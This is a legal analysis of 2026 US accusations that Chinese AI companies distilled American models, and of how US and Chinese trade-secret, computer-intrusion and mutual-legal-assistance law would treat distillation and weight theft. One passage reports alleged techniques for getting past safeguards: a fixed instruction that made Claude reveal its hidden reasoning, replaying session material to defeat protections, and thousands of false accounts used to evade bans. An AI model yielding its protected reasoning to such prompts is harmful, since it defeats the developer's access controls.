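On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The models they queried included versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

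The advisory's legal wording is cautious. It alleges that the companies gained "unauthorized access, consequently violating U.S. AI companies' terms of use". This conflates two things, because under American law breaking a website's terms does not by itself make access unauthorized in the criminal sense. The executive summary cites no statute, does not mention trade secrets, and calls distillation in general a legitimate technique. The phrase "theft of trade secrets" comes from the headline of a CNN report, Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* (2026). In that report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatens sanctions for campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation does not.

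The developers have published larger and more specific numbers. In February, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A later report accused seven Chinese laboratories, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these totals from it:

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
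|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | June and July |

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made almost three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which is more than a person could type. On 30 September OpenAI said that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked the campaign's core to people associated with Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. These figures all come from companies that compete with the accused, and a court would want to see the logs behind them.

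Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that the six companies did not immediately respond to the advisory. Moonshot later declined to comment to AFP. It had earlier told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

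Beijing rejected the accusation as an attack on China's AI industry. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China's progress reflected its own strength in science and technology. Chinese state media had made a broader argument in June, when Anthropic accused Alibaba. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute, says the whole industry uses distillation and Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder".

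Chinese officials were slightly more flexible in private. When US Commerce Department officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique but said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual-property theft, according to NDTV. It made no concrete commitment. Chinese developers have since asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organized collection of its output.

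### No criminal charge so far

As of early December 2026, no prosecutor in either country is publicly known to have charged anyone with a crime for distilling a model. The agencies advised developers to protect themselves, for example by giving suspected copiers weaker answers without telling them (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). The Commerce Department also began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, under a rule in force since 19 November that applies whether or not a company has distilled a model (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). As of mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese model developer on the Entity List over distillation (CTB with Zhou Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese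 Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026).

Prosecutors have been more willing to bring charges over hardware. In the autumn they charged the owner of a California company with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Export law clearly forbids shipping those servers without a licence, but no statute clearly forbids training a model on another model's answers. Most suspects in the distillation cases are also out of reach in China, so the absence of charges does not prove that the Justice Department thinks the conduct is lawful.

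### Whether the company obtains a secret

Trade-secret crimes in both countries require a secret. A single answer from a model is no longer secret once the developer sells it to a customer who may show it to anyone, so a case for liability must rest on some other secret.

Sarah Tishler, an American commercial litigator, discusses one theory in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article for her law firm, Beck Reed Riden. The theory is that the secret is everything the model has learned, taken together, which the developer makes available only through controlled access. Distillation would then extract something the developer deliberately kept back. The objection is that the company doing the copying sees what the model does but doesn't learn how it works. Similarly, a cook who tastes a rival's sauce until he can make one like it has not taken the recipe, even if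 the two sauces are hard to tell apart.

Many public answers may also together be a trade secret. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that this could be misappropriation even though no single quote was secret, because "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". It compared the program to the aerial photography in the DuPont case. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation.

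The comparison is imperfect because Compulife's quotes came from an existing secret database, part of which the program was rebuilding, while a language model generates answers only when asked. No number of those answers will reproduce the weights. *Compulife* was also a civil case. American courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a judge might accept the argument in a suit for damages but reject it in a prosecution.

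The developers' best candidate for a trade secret is the hidden reasoning. Many models write long working notes before they answer, and developers often show users only a summary. According to Infobae, Anthropic says that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude expose its reasoning, and that Moonshot got around the protections by replaying material from one session in another. This text meets much of the definition of a trade secret, because developers try to hide it, do not sell it, and could lose value if rivals trained on it, since it shows the steps as well as the result. A defence lawyer would answer that a developer has not protected the text very well if anyone can get it with a cleverly worded request. That answer would be less convincing if the developer had blocked the trick and the company had found a way around the block.

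### Reverse engineering and improper means

Both countries generally allow reverse engineering, and in the United States section 1839(6) expressly excludes it from the "improper means" of acquiring a secret. Tishler says the obvious defence is that the company paid the access fees, queried the model to learn how it behaves and built a competitor. She counters that the customer never receives the model he is supposedly taking apart, unlike a buyer who takes apart a machine.

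Section 1832 has its own list of prohibited acts, which includes obtaining a secret "by fraud, artifice, or deception", instead of using the term "improper means". When Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act, its sponsors said prosecutors should ask whether the accused had done one of the listed acts, not whether he had reverse engineered something. They added that replicating a secret after lawfully gaining access to it should be fine. A false account could therefore matter a great deal, because a company that lies about who it is has a weaker claim to lawful access.

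The definition of improper means includes misrepresentation, which describes a false account well. It also includes breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but breaking the terms of use doesn't fit that description. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from training competing models on the answers, which is different from requiring them to keep the answers secret. Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking such terms turns reverse engineering into misappropriation. Even if it does, a prosecutor would still have to identify the secret, since lying to buy something on public sale doesn't make it confidential.

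Intent would also be hard to prove. Section 1832 requires at least that the defendant know the information is proprietary, and managers could say they were doing what everyone does. They could quote Elon Musk, who admitted while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and called it standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. A defendant could also say, as Beck Reed Riden's article anticipates, that it used the answers only to test its model, not to train it. The same queries could serve either purpose, so a prosecutor would need the company's internal training records, which in these cases are in China.

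### False accounts and unauthorized access

The CFAA does not require the information taken to be secret, so it avoids much of this trouble. But it does require unauthorized access, which after *Van Buren* means entering a part of a system that is closed to the user. American courts have been reluctant to let a website's terms decide whether access is authorized. In 2008 a Los Angeles jury convicted Lori Drew of unauthorized access for helping to create a fake MySpace profile, against the site's terms, to deceive a teenage girl. The judge threw out the conviction the next year because the statute would be too vague if it let every website owner define crimes in its terms.

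A company that comes back after the developer has shut it out is in a weaker legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a civil case, a federal appeals court held that a breach of terms was not enough by itself to make access unauthorized. But it found that Power Ventures had acted without authorization, because it kept collecting data after Facebook had sent it a letter withdrawing permission and had blocked its IP addresses. Some distillation campaigns look similar. If Anthropic bans a company and blocks its accounts, and the company returns the next day under 200 new names, a prosecutor can argue that its access was unauthorized. The company's lawyer would reply that the service was open to any paying customer and that the company only lied about its name. The charge would be stronger still if the company also defeated the controls that hide the model's reasoning, because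 that part was closed to every customer.

A prosecutor could also consider wire fraud. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of a painting contractor who had won public work by lying about his suppliers, even though he did not set out to cause the customer an economic loss. A company that lies about its identity to buy answers could be guilty on similar reasoning, if the answers count as property. But China's fraud offence is narrower, and a copier who paid the full price would have an obvious defence. The advisory describes teams sharing premium subscriptions, which might help a prosecutor there because the developer could show fees it never received.

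### The same conduct under Chinese law

False accounts might count as improper means under Article 219, which lists fraud and electronic intrusion, but the company must still have obtained a secret, as under section 1832. The company could also claim reverse engineering as a defense. The Supreme People's Court's 2020 rules on trade secrets define this as using technical means, such as disassembly or analysis, to get technical information from a product obtained through public channels. That definition fits a machine better than an online service, and the defense isn't available to someone who has already obtained the secret improperly. Prosecutors also couldn't bring the copyright charge they used in the solar-inverter case, because a distiller doesn't copy a program.

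The Anti-Unfair Competition Law comes closer to covering distillation. Since October 2025, its Article 13 has prohibited businesses from using fraud, or getting around technical controls, to obtain and use data that a competitor lawfully holds. A model's hidden reasoning might count as such data. The law's general clause, which decided *Douyin v. Yiruike*, could also apply, although Yiruike had copied parameters and a distiller has not. Violating either provision would have only civil or administrative consequences, so neither could establish dual criminality.

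The more serious risk for a distiller in China is Article 285, which covers obtaining data from a computer system by intrusion or "other technical means". In 2017 a Beijing court convicted a Shanghai company, Shengpin, and four people under this article for collecting videos from the servers of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They had forged device identifiers to pass an identity check and disguised their internet addresses to avoid limits on the number of visits. The court put the loss at 20,000 yuan, twice the threshold for a crime.

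Those methods are close to what the American developers allege. Chinese prosecutors' broad definition of intrusion would also help the case, and a developer could try to count the money it spent investigating and blocking thousands of accounts as its loss. A defence lawyer would point out that ByteDance's videos were already stored on its servers, whereas a model produces each answer on request and the distiller usually pays for it. Still, a Chinese prosecutor bringing this case would have a better precedent than an American prosecutor would.

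### Crime in both countries, or in neither

A company that opens accounts in its own name, pays for the answers and trains a rival model on them against the terms of use probably has not committed a crime in either country, though it may owe the developer damages. This is less certain if the company used false names to evade bans or broke through controls to get the model's hidden reasoning. An intrusion charge is then arguable under the CFAA in the United States and easier to argue under Article 285 in China. No court in either country is publicly known to have decided such a case.

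Calling distillation "theft" in a request to Beijing would invite a misleading comparison with copying weights. Dual criminality depends on the conduct, whatever the request calls it, but the word would lead Chinese officials to Article 219, and they would ask which secret the company had obtained. If the summary of facts described only the extraction of "capabilities", they could reply in good faith that the company had bought answers that were on public sale. If the company had copied the weights, the secret would be a file that the developer never released, and there would be a log of who copied it and a way to prove that the file in Shenzhen is the same one.

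American officials also have a reason to be careful with the word "theft". In July, Beijing accused American AI companies of training their models on Chinese examples, according to The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026). If Washington treated every use of a rival's output as a crime, it could expect similar requests from Beijing.

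A request to China for help with a distillation case would have a better chance if it relied on the CFAA and described specific facts, such as when the company was banned, the false accounts it then opened and the access control it bypassed. An American prosecutor with evidence of both copied weights and distillation should describe them separately, so that Chinese officials who refused to help with distillation would have no reason to refuse help with the weights.

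## A request for help tested step by step

Suppose police have arrested the engineer in the example case. The developer's logs show him copying the weights, but the proof that the company in Shenzhen received and ran them is in server records, bank statements and messages in China. The company has no office in the United States, so an American prosecutor has little choice but to ask China for that proof.

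### Writing the request

The prosecutor first sends the draft to the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which acts for the Attorney General under the 2000 Agreement and sends requests to China's Ministry of Justice. Under Article 4 of the Agreement, in the text kept by "The World and Japan" Database, the request must state the facts, the legal provisions and the possible punishments, name the authority running the case, describe the evidence, explain why it is relevant and give a deadline. A request for a search should describe the place precisely, and a request to question a witness should list the questions. The document needs a signature or seal and a Chinese translation, but no other authentication.

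Under their rules, either country may refuse help that has no substantial connection with the case. The prosecutor should therefore ask for records of the servers that ran the model and of the payments to the engineer, along with the managers' testimony, and leave out the company's other products. She does not need all two terabytes of weights, because Chinese police could calculate a hash on the spot or send a sample.

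The company could delete the file within minutes of hearing about the request. In urgent situations, Article 4 allows China to accept a request in another form if the United States confirms it in writing within 15 days, so the prosecutor could ask China to freeze the servers' contents and send the full request afterwards. She can also ask China to keep the request confidential. If China cannot guarantee that, Article 7 requires it to tell the United States, which then decides whether to go ahead.

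An American court must also be able to use the evidence. The US Constitution gives a defendant the right to question the witnesses against him, so a statement that Chinese police took from a manager without the defense present often couldn't be used against the engineer. Article 9 requires China to let people named in the request attend the questioning and ask questions, as far as Chinese law permits.

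A defendant may also need the Agreement to obtain evidence, but it gives private parties no right to do so, so he depends on the government that is prosecuting him. According to Judge Robinson's *Memorandum and Order*, the US government sent Beijing a request in September 2021 on behalf of Feng Tao, a professor in Kansas accused of hiding his ties to China, to question four possible defence witnesses.

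### Describing the conduct

For the engineer and the managers, the summary of facts should follow Article 219, even though the charge is section 1832. It should state that the developer had never published the weights and that the engineer's contract forbade him to take them out of the company, and it should explain how the developer limited access to them. It should then describe the copying, the transfer and what the managers knew. These facts also prove most of the American offence.

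The summary must also show that the case meets Article 219's threshold, so the prosecutor should attach the licence fee estimate and the invoices for securing the developer's network. She can cite the offence as 18 U.S.C. section 1832 and omit the name "Economic Espionage Act", which wrongly suggests a charge of espionage.

If the managers accepted the file only after the theft, the threshold causes a problem, because the best evidence of the developer's lost profits or the company's gains is in the sales records the prosecutor is requesting. She could estimate sales from the company's prices and number of users. She could also base the request on the engineer's conduct, because dual criminality concerns the conduct under investigation, not who holds the evidence. If his copying would be a crime in China, the company's server records are evidence of that crime, whether or not its managers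 committed one.

In the intrusion variant, the summary should follow Article 285 by describing how the developer closed its network to outsiders, how the hacker got in, what he copied, and either what he was paid or what the developer spent on repairs. The request also needs the facts for Article 219 to cover managers who bought the file afterwards. Those facts provide a fallback if Chinese officials doubt that Article 285 protects computers abroad.

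### Review in China

Under Article 15 of China's 2018 Assistance Law, the Ministry of Justice checks the request and can then ask for more material. It can also refuse at once if the request clearly harms China's sovereignty, security or public interest. Otherwise it forwards the request. In a theft or hacking case, the request would most likely go to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

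If the police ministry does not refuse, Article 16 lets it assign the request to a police force in Shenzhen or ask for more material. It can also set conditions, which the United States must accept in writing. If the request would interfere with a Chinese case, the ministry can postpone it. The Shenzhen police would collect the evidence under Chinese procedure and report back through the same chain.

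Article 4 of the Law blocks the obvious ways around a formal request. Foreign investigators may not gather evidence in China without approval, and nobody in China may give a foreign state evidence for a criminal case without it. An employee of the company who emailed the server logs to the FBI would violate this rule, as would a cloud provider that handed over its records.

Chinese law sets no clear deadline for answering a request for help. According to Han Kun Law Offices (2024), practitioners say a case typically takes six months to a year, and some take several years. If newer models make the stolen one obsolete after two years, the evidence may arrive when the weights have lost most of their value. An American court can extend the time limit for bringing charges by up to three years while it waits for foreign evidence, but can delay a trial for that reason by only one year. The prosecutor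 might therefore have to try the engineer without the records from Shenzhen.

### A Chinese request to the United States

In the reversed variant, the Chinese police prepare the request, their ministry approves it, and the Ministry of Justice sends it to the US Attorney General with an English translation. The Office of International Affairs reviews it, and a federal prosecutor can take it to a judge. The summary has to cover the intent and knowledge that section 1832 requires.

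The judge could approve a search of the American company's offices. She could also order the company to produce documents or an employee to testify, and section 3512 allows those two orders regardless of the maximum sentence.

China might also ask for the file itself. If the American company had continued training the weights, the file would contain that company's work as well as the Chinese developer's. American officials could offer a hash and a sample instead, or send the file on condition that China return it. They might find it harder to help remove the model from use. Article 16 of the Agreement lets the two countries help each other confiscate the proceeds and tools of a crime, but other copies of the weights may remain after a drive is seized.

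The trade-secret request fails at the start if the Chinese developer has published the weights, because they are no longer secret. An American company that downloads them from a public site commits no crime, and any breach of the licence is a civil matter. If the engineer copied the weights a month before publication, they were still secret at the time, but American prosecutors would hardly treat the head start as a priority. If a hacker broke into the developer's network to get the file, Beijing could still cite the intrusion.

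American officials would also consider what would happen to the engineer. ChinaFile's *Should the U.S. Extradite Chinese Wanted by Beijing?* describes an older dispute over the return of suspects. The State Department said it would not forcibly return any foreign national to a country without fair trials, and China's police ministry called American authorities "prejudiced" against its legal system. Legal assistance doesn't involve handing over a suspect, but American server records could help convict the engineer in China, so concern about unfair trials might also lead Washington to refuse the request or set conditions.

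### Which conduct is a crime in both countries

The table compares conduct that a request might describe. The weights are a trade secret in every row unless otherwise noted. A partial match means that the answer depends on an unsettled question, or that only some versions of the conduct are crimes in both countries.

| Conduct | United States | China | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider copies the weights with his own login for a rival | Section 1832 | Article 219, from 300,000 yuan | Match |
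| A company accepts and runs weights that it knows someone stole | Section 1832, for receiving and possessing them | Article 219, from 300,000 yuan | Match |
| An outsider breaks in and copies the weights for money | CFAA and section 1832 | Articles 285 and 219 | Match |
| A hacker copies the weights for a foreign government | CFAA, sections 1831 and 1832 | Articles 285 and 219, or 219-1 for a recipient outside China | Match |
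| An insider posts the weights online out of conviction | Section 1832 is doubtful | Article 219 | Partial match |
| An insider with a valid login copies weights too badly protected to be a secret | No federal offence, but an offence in some states | Article 285 is arguable | Partial match |
| Someone sells a hacking tool and takes no other part | Only as a helper or conspirator | Article 285 | Partial match |
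| A company distills a model through false accounts after a ban | CFAA is arguable | Article 285 is arguable | Partial match |
| An insider copies a minor secret, worth under 300,000 yuan, for a company in China | Section 1832 | Below the threshold of Article 219 | No match |
| A company buys weights that are not a secret from a hacker | No federal offence | Article 312, for dealing in stolen data | No match |
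| A company distills a model through accounts in its own name | Probably no offence | Probably no offence | No match |
| Anyone copies published weights | No offence | No offence | No match |

### Refusal after a match

Even if the conduct is a crime in both countries, Article 3 of the Agreement lets the requested state refuse if the request would harm its sovereignty, security, public order, important public policy or "other essential interests". The Agreement does not define these terms, and each state decides for itself whether they apply. Chinese officials could argue, for instance, that the servers in Shenzhen also hold government customers' data, or that exposing a leading AI company's systems to the FBI would harm national security.

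International law puts some limits on the loose wording. In 2008 the International Court of Justice ruled on France's refusal to send Djibouti a judge's case file under a treaty with a similar clause. The court accepted that France had wide discretion but held that it had to use that discretion in good faith. It found that France had broken the treaty by not giving its reasons for refusing. The United States could not easily get such a ruling against China, because the 2000 Agreement leaves disputes to the two central authorities and then to diplomats, and neither country accepts the court's general jurisdiction.

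Either state may also refuse if the case concerns a political offence or if the request is politically motivated. Courts have traditionally counted treason, sedition and espionage as political offences, which is another reason to avoid section 1831. Disputes over motive are harder to avoid. Chinese officials could point to Washington's public accusations against Chinese AI companies, or to the Justice Department's former "China Initiative". American officials could suspect a political motive if Beijing asked for evidence against an engineer who had criticized the Chinese government.

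The Agreement and China's 2018 Assistance Law treat parallel cases differently. Under the Agreement, a state may refuse help if it has already reached a final decision on the same suspect for the same offence, but if its investigation is still under way, it may only delay help or set conditions. The Assistance Law allows China to refuse as soon as its own authorities are investigating the crime. The United States could object that a domestic statute does not excuse a state from an international agreement, but it would still have trouble proving that a Chinese investigation existed only to block the request. A Chinese verdict on the managers should not block evidence against the engineer, since he is a different suspect.

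China's Ministry of Justice must consult the United States before refusing, even where the 2018 Law lets it refuse at once, but neither side has to agree. The ministry might offer the server records for the engineer's trial only. If Washington accepted, it could not use them against the managers. But China could not demand complete secrecy, because American prosecutors must give the defence evidence that helps it. Article 7 allows this if they notify China first.

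### Theft directed by a state

Suppose a Chinese intelligence officer hires the hacker in the intrusion variant and gives the weights to a military laboratory. The hacker does the same things as before, and Articles 285 and 219 make no exception for a patriotic motive. Chinese officials would see a serious crime if a foreign service stole a Chinese developer's weights. When the service is Chinese, they might argue that its orders made the intrusion lawful, but they would not need that argument.

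Records showing who gave the order would expose an intelligence operation, and any government would consider that a threat to its security. China's Ministry of Justice could refuse the request immediately or forward it to the Ministry of State Security, even if that ministry had ordered the theft. The United States would very probably refuse too if Beijing asked for evidence of an American agency's operation against a Chinese laboratory.

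Leaving the state out of the summary would not help the prosecutor much. Article 4 requires the relevant facts, and Article 7 limits use of the evidence to the case described unless China consents to another use. If the records revealed the officer's role, the prosecutor would need that consent to use them for a charge under section 1831. Asking would also warn the service that the FBI had traced the theft.

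### How the Agreement has worked

The best public figures come from a dispute about North Korea. American investigators suspected a company of getting dollars for a North Korean state entity. In December 2017, they subpoenaed three Chinese banks for records about the company instead of using the Agreement. The banks refused because Chinese law forbade them to hand over the records that way, and a federal court held them in contempt.

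An appeals court upheld the orders in July 2019. In *In re Sealed*, Judge Tatel summarized the Justice Department's evidence about the Agreement. Over about ten years, the department had sent China 50 requests for bank records. It received no records for 35 of them and considered most of the other 15 responses inadequate or late. Ten of the 50 requests were from the last two years, and at most one of those had brought a response.

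The US government submitted these numbers in a lawsuit where it benefited from showing that requests were useless. They cover only bank records and do not show how often China thought it had no matching offence. But bank records are among the simplest things to send, so a request for an AI company's server logs is unlikely to be easier. China's Ministry of Justice had promised the court to "promptly review and process" a request, but the judges accepted that the US government did not have to make one.

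Other evidence supports the department's. Cassella (2019), discussing the same case, reports that two American delegations went to China and failed to get answers to many outstanding requests in other cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information about the Department of Justice's Attorney General China Initiative* also lists better Chinese responses to requests as a goal. According to Scolaro, both prosecutors and defence lawyers have noted the Agreement's limits, and the two countries act alone where their interests diverge. Scolaro thought a formal treaty could show a deeper commitment but considered it politically unfeasible in 2019.

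From the Chinese side, an article in China Justice Observer criticizes American courts for bypassing the Agreement by ordering Chinese banks to produce evidence directly, and calls for a more detailed agreement, especially on terrorism, money laundering, tax evasion and intellectual property. The United States has also often refused to help China in criminal cases, partly because of concerns about the Chinese legal system.

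A subpoena to a bank could give the prosecutor in the example case some payment records, but not the server logs she also needs. If the company in Shenzhen paid the engineer in dollars, its bank probably used an account at an American bank, and US law lets the Attorney General demand records related to such accounts. In the North Korean case, the court allowed a demand for all of a company's transactions only because that company seemed to exist solely to obtain dollars. A working AI company does not, so the demand would probably cover only the dollar payments. The judges also gave great weight to stopping a nuclear weapons programme. In an earlier, ordinary criminal case, their court had refused to make a bank break foreign law. A commercial theft is closer to that case unless the government can show a threat to national security.

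### The Sinovel case

Sinovel, the Chinese turbine maker that received AMSC's stolen source code, was AMSC's largest customer at the time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets* gives the facts prosecutors proved at trial. In March 2011, Sinovel had contracts with AMSC worth more than $800 million. Two of its employees, Su Liying and Zhao Haichun, persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, who headed an engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to join Sinovel and steal the code. On 7 March, he secretly downloaded it from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt. Sinovel later installed software made from the code in turbines in Massachusetts.

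The conduct should have passed the dual criminality test. Article 219 already covered theft of a secret and knowing use by a recipient, and the threshold at the time, 500,000 yuan, was far below the value of the contracts. An Austrian court sentenced Karabasevic to a year in jail after he pleaded guilty, according to Eco-Business' *AMSC taking Sinovel infringement suit to China's supreme court*.

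AMSC asked the Chinese police in September 2011 to bring a criminal case against Sinovel and some of its employees. Nearly two years later, AMSC believed the police had not begun to investigate, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. This is AMSC's account, and the police may have had reasons they did not publish. Sinovel denied any wrongdoing. IEEE Spectrum's *Chinese Wind Company Charged With Corporate Espionage* quotes John Kerry, who had called the dispute "a real test of China's commitment to the rule of law" when he was a senator from Massachusetts.

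The Chinese courts did more than the police, but they moved slowly. AMSC brought four cases, and much of the early argument was about whether its contracts required arbitration. In February 2012 a court in Hainan dismissed a small copyright claim on that ground, while a Beijing court declined to dismiss one for $6 million. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reported that only these two cases had moved forward after two years. According to Windtech International, the Supreme People's Court then ruled that both could proceed separately from the arbitration.

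The trade-secret claim was much larger, at 450 million dollars. AMSC's Chinese law firm, Lifang & Partners, describes it as complicated and highly technical in *American Superconductor received USD$ 57.5 million settlement money in IP disputes* (2018). No Chinese court is publicly known to have held Sinovel liable before the companies settled all their commercial disputes in 2018. Sinovel agreed to pay 57.5 million dollars, about seven percent of the value of the contracts.

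American prosecutors charged Sinovel, Su, Zhao and Karabasevic in June 2013, and a jury convicted the company in January 2018 of conspiracy, trade-secret theft and wire fraud. The Justice Department credited Austrian police and prosecutors, the American builders of the Massachusetts turbines, and the FBI's office in Beijing, but no Chinese agency. It did not say whether it had asked China for help. According to Raymond (2018), the charges against the three individuals were still pending at the time of the verdict, with Su and Zhao in China and Karabasevic in Serbia.

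In July 2018 the judge fined Sinovel $1.5 million and put it on probation for a year. Sinovel had already paid AMSC $32.5 million and had to pay the rest of the settlement during its probation, plus $850,000 to other victims (DelGatto, 2018, *Sinovel Fined for AMSC Trade Secret Theft*). The American case therefore helped AMSC collect the settlement.

Sinovel's turbines were running in Massachusetts, so investigators could examine the software without asking China. Prosecutors might not have that advantage in a case about weights. If the company in Shenzhen sold its model's answers to Americans, the developer could ask both models the same unusual questions and compare the probabilities they gave to each token. Near-perfect agreement would be strong evidence that the weights were the same. If the company served only customers in China, American investigators might have little more than the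 engineer's messages and the developer's logs.
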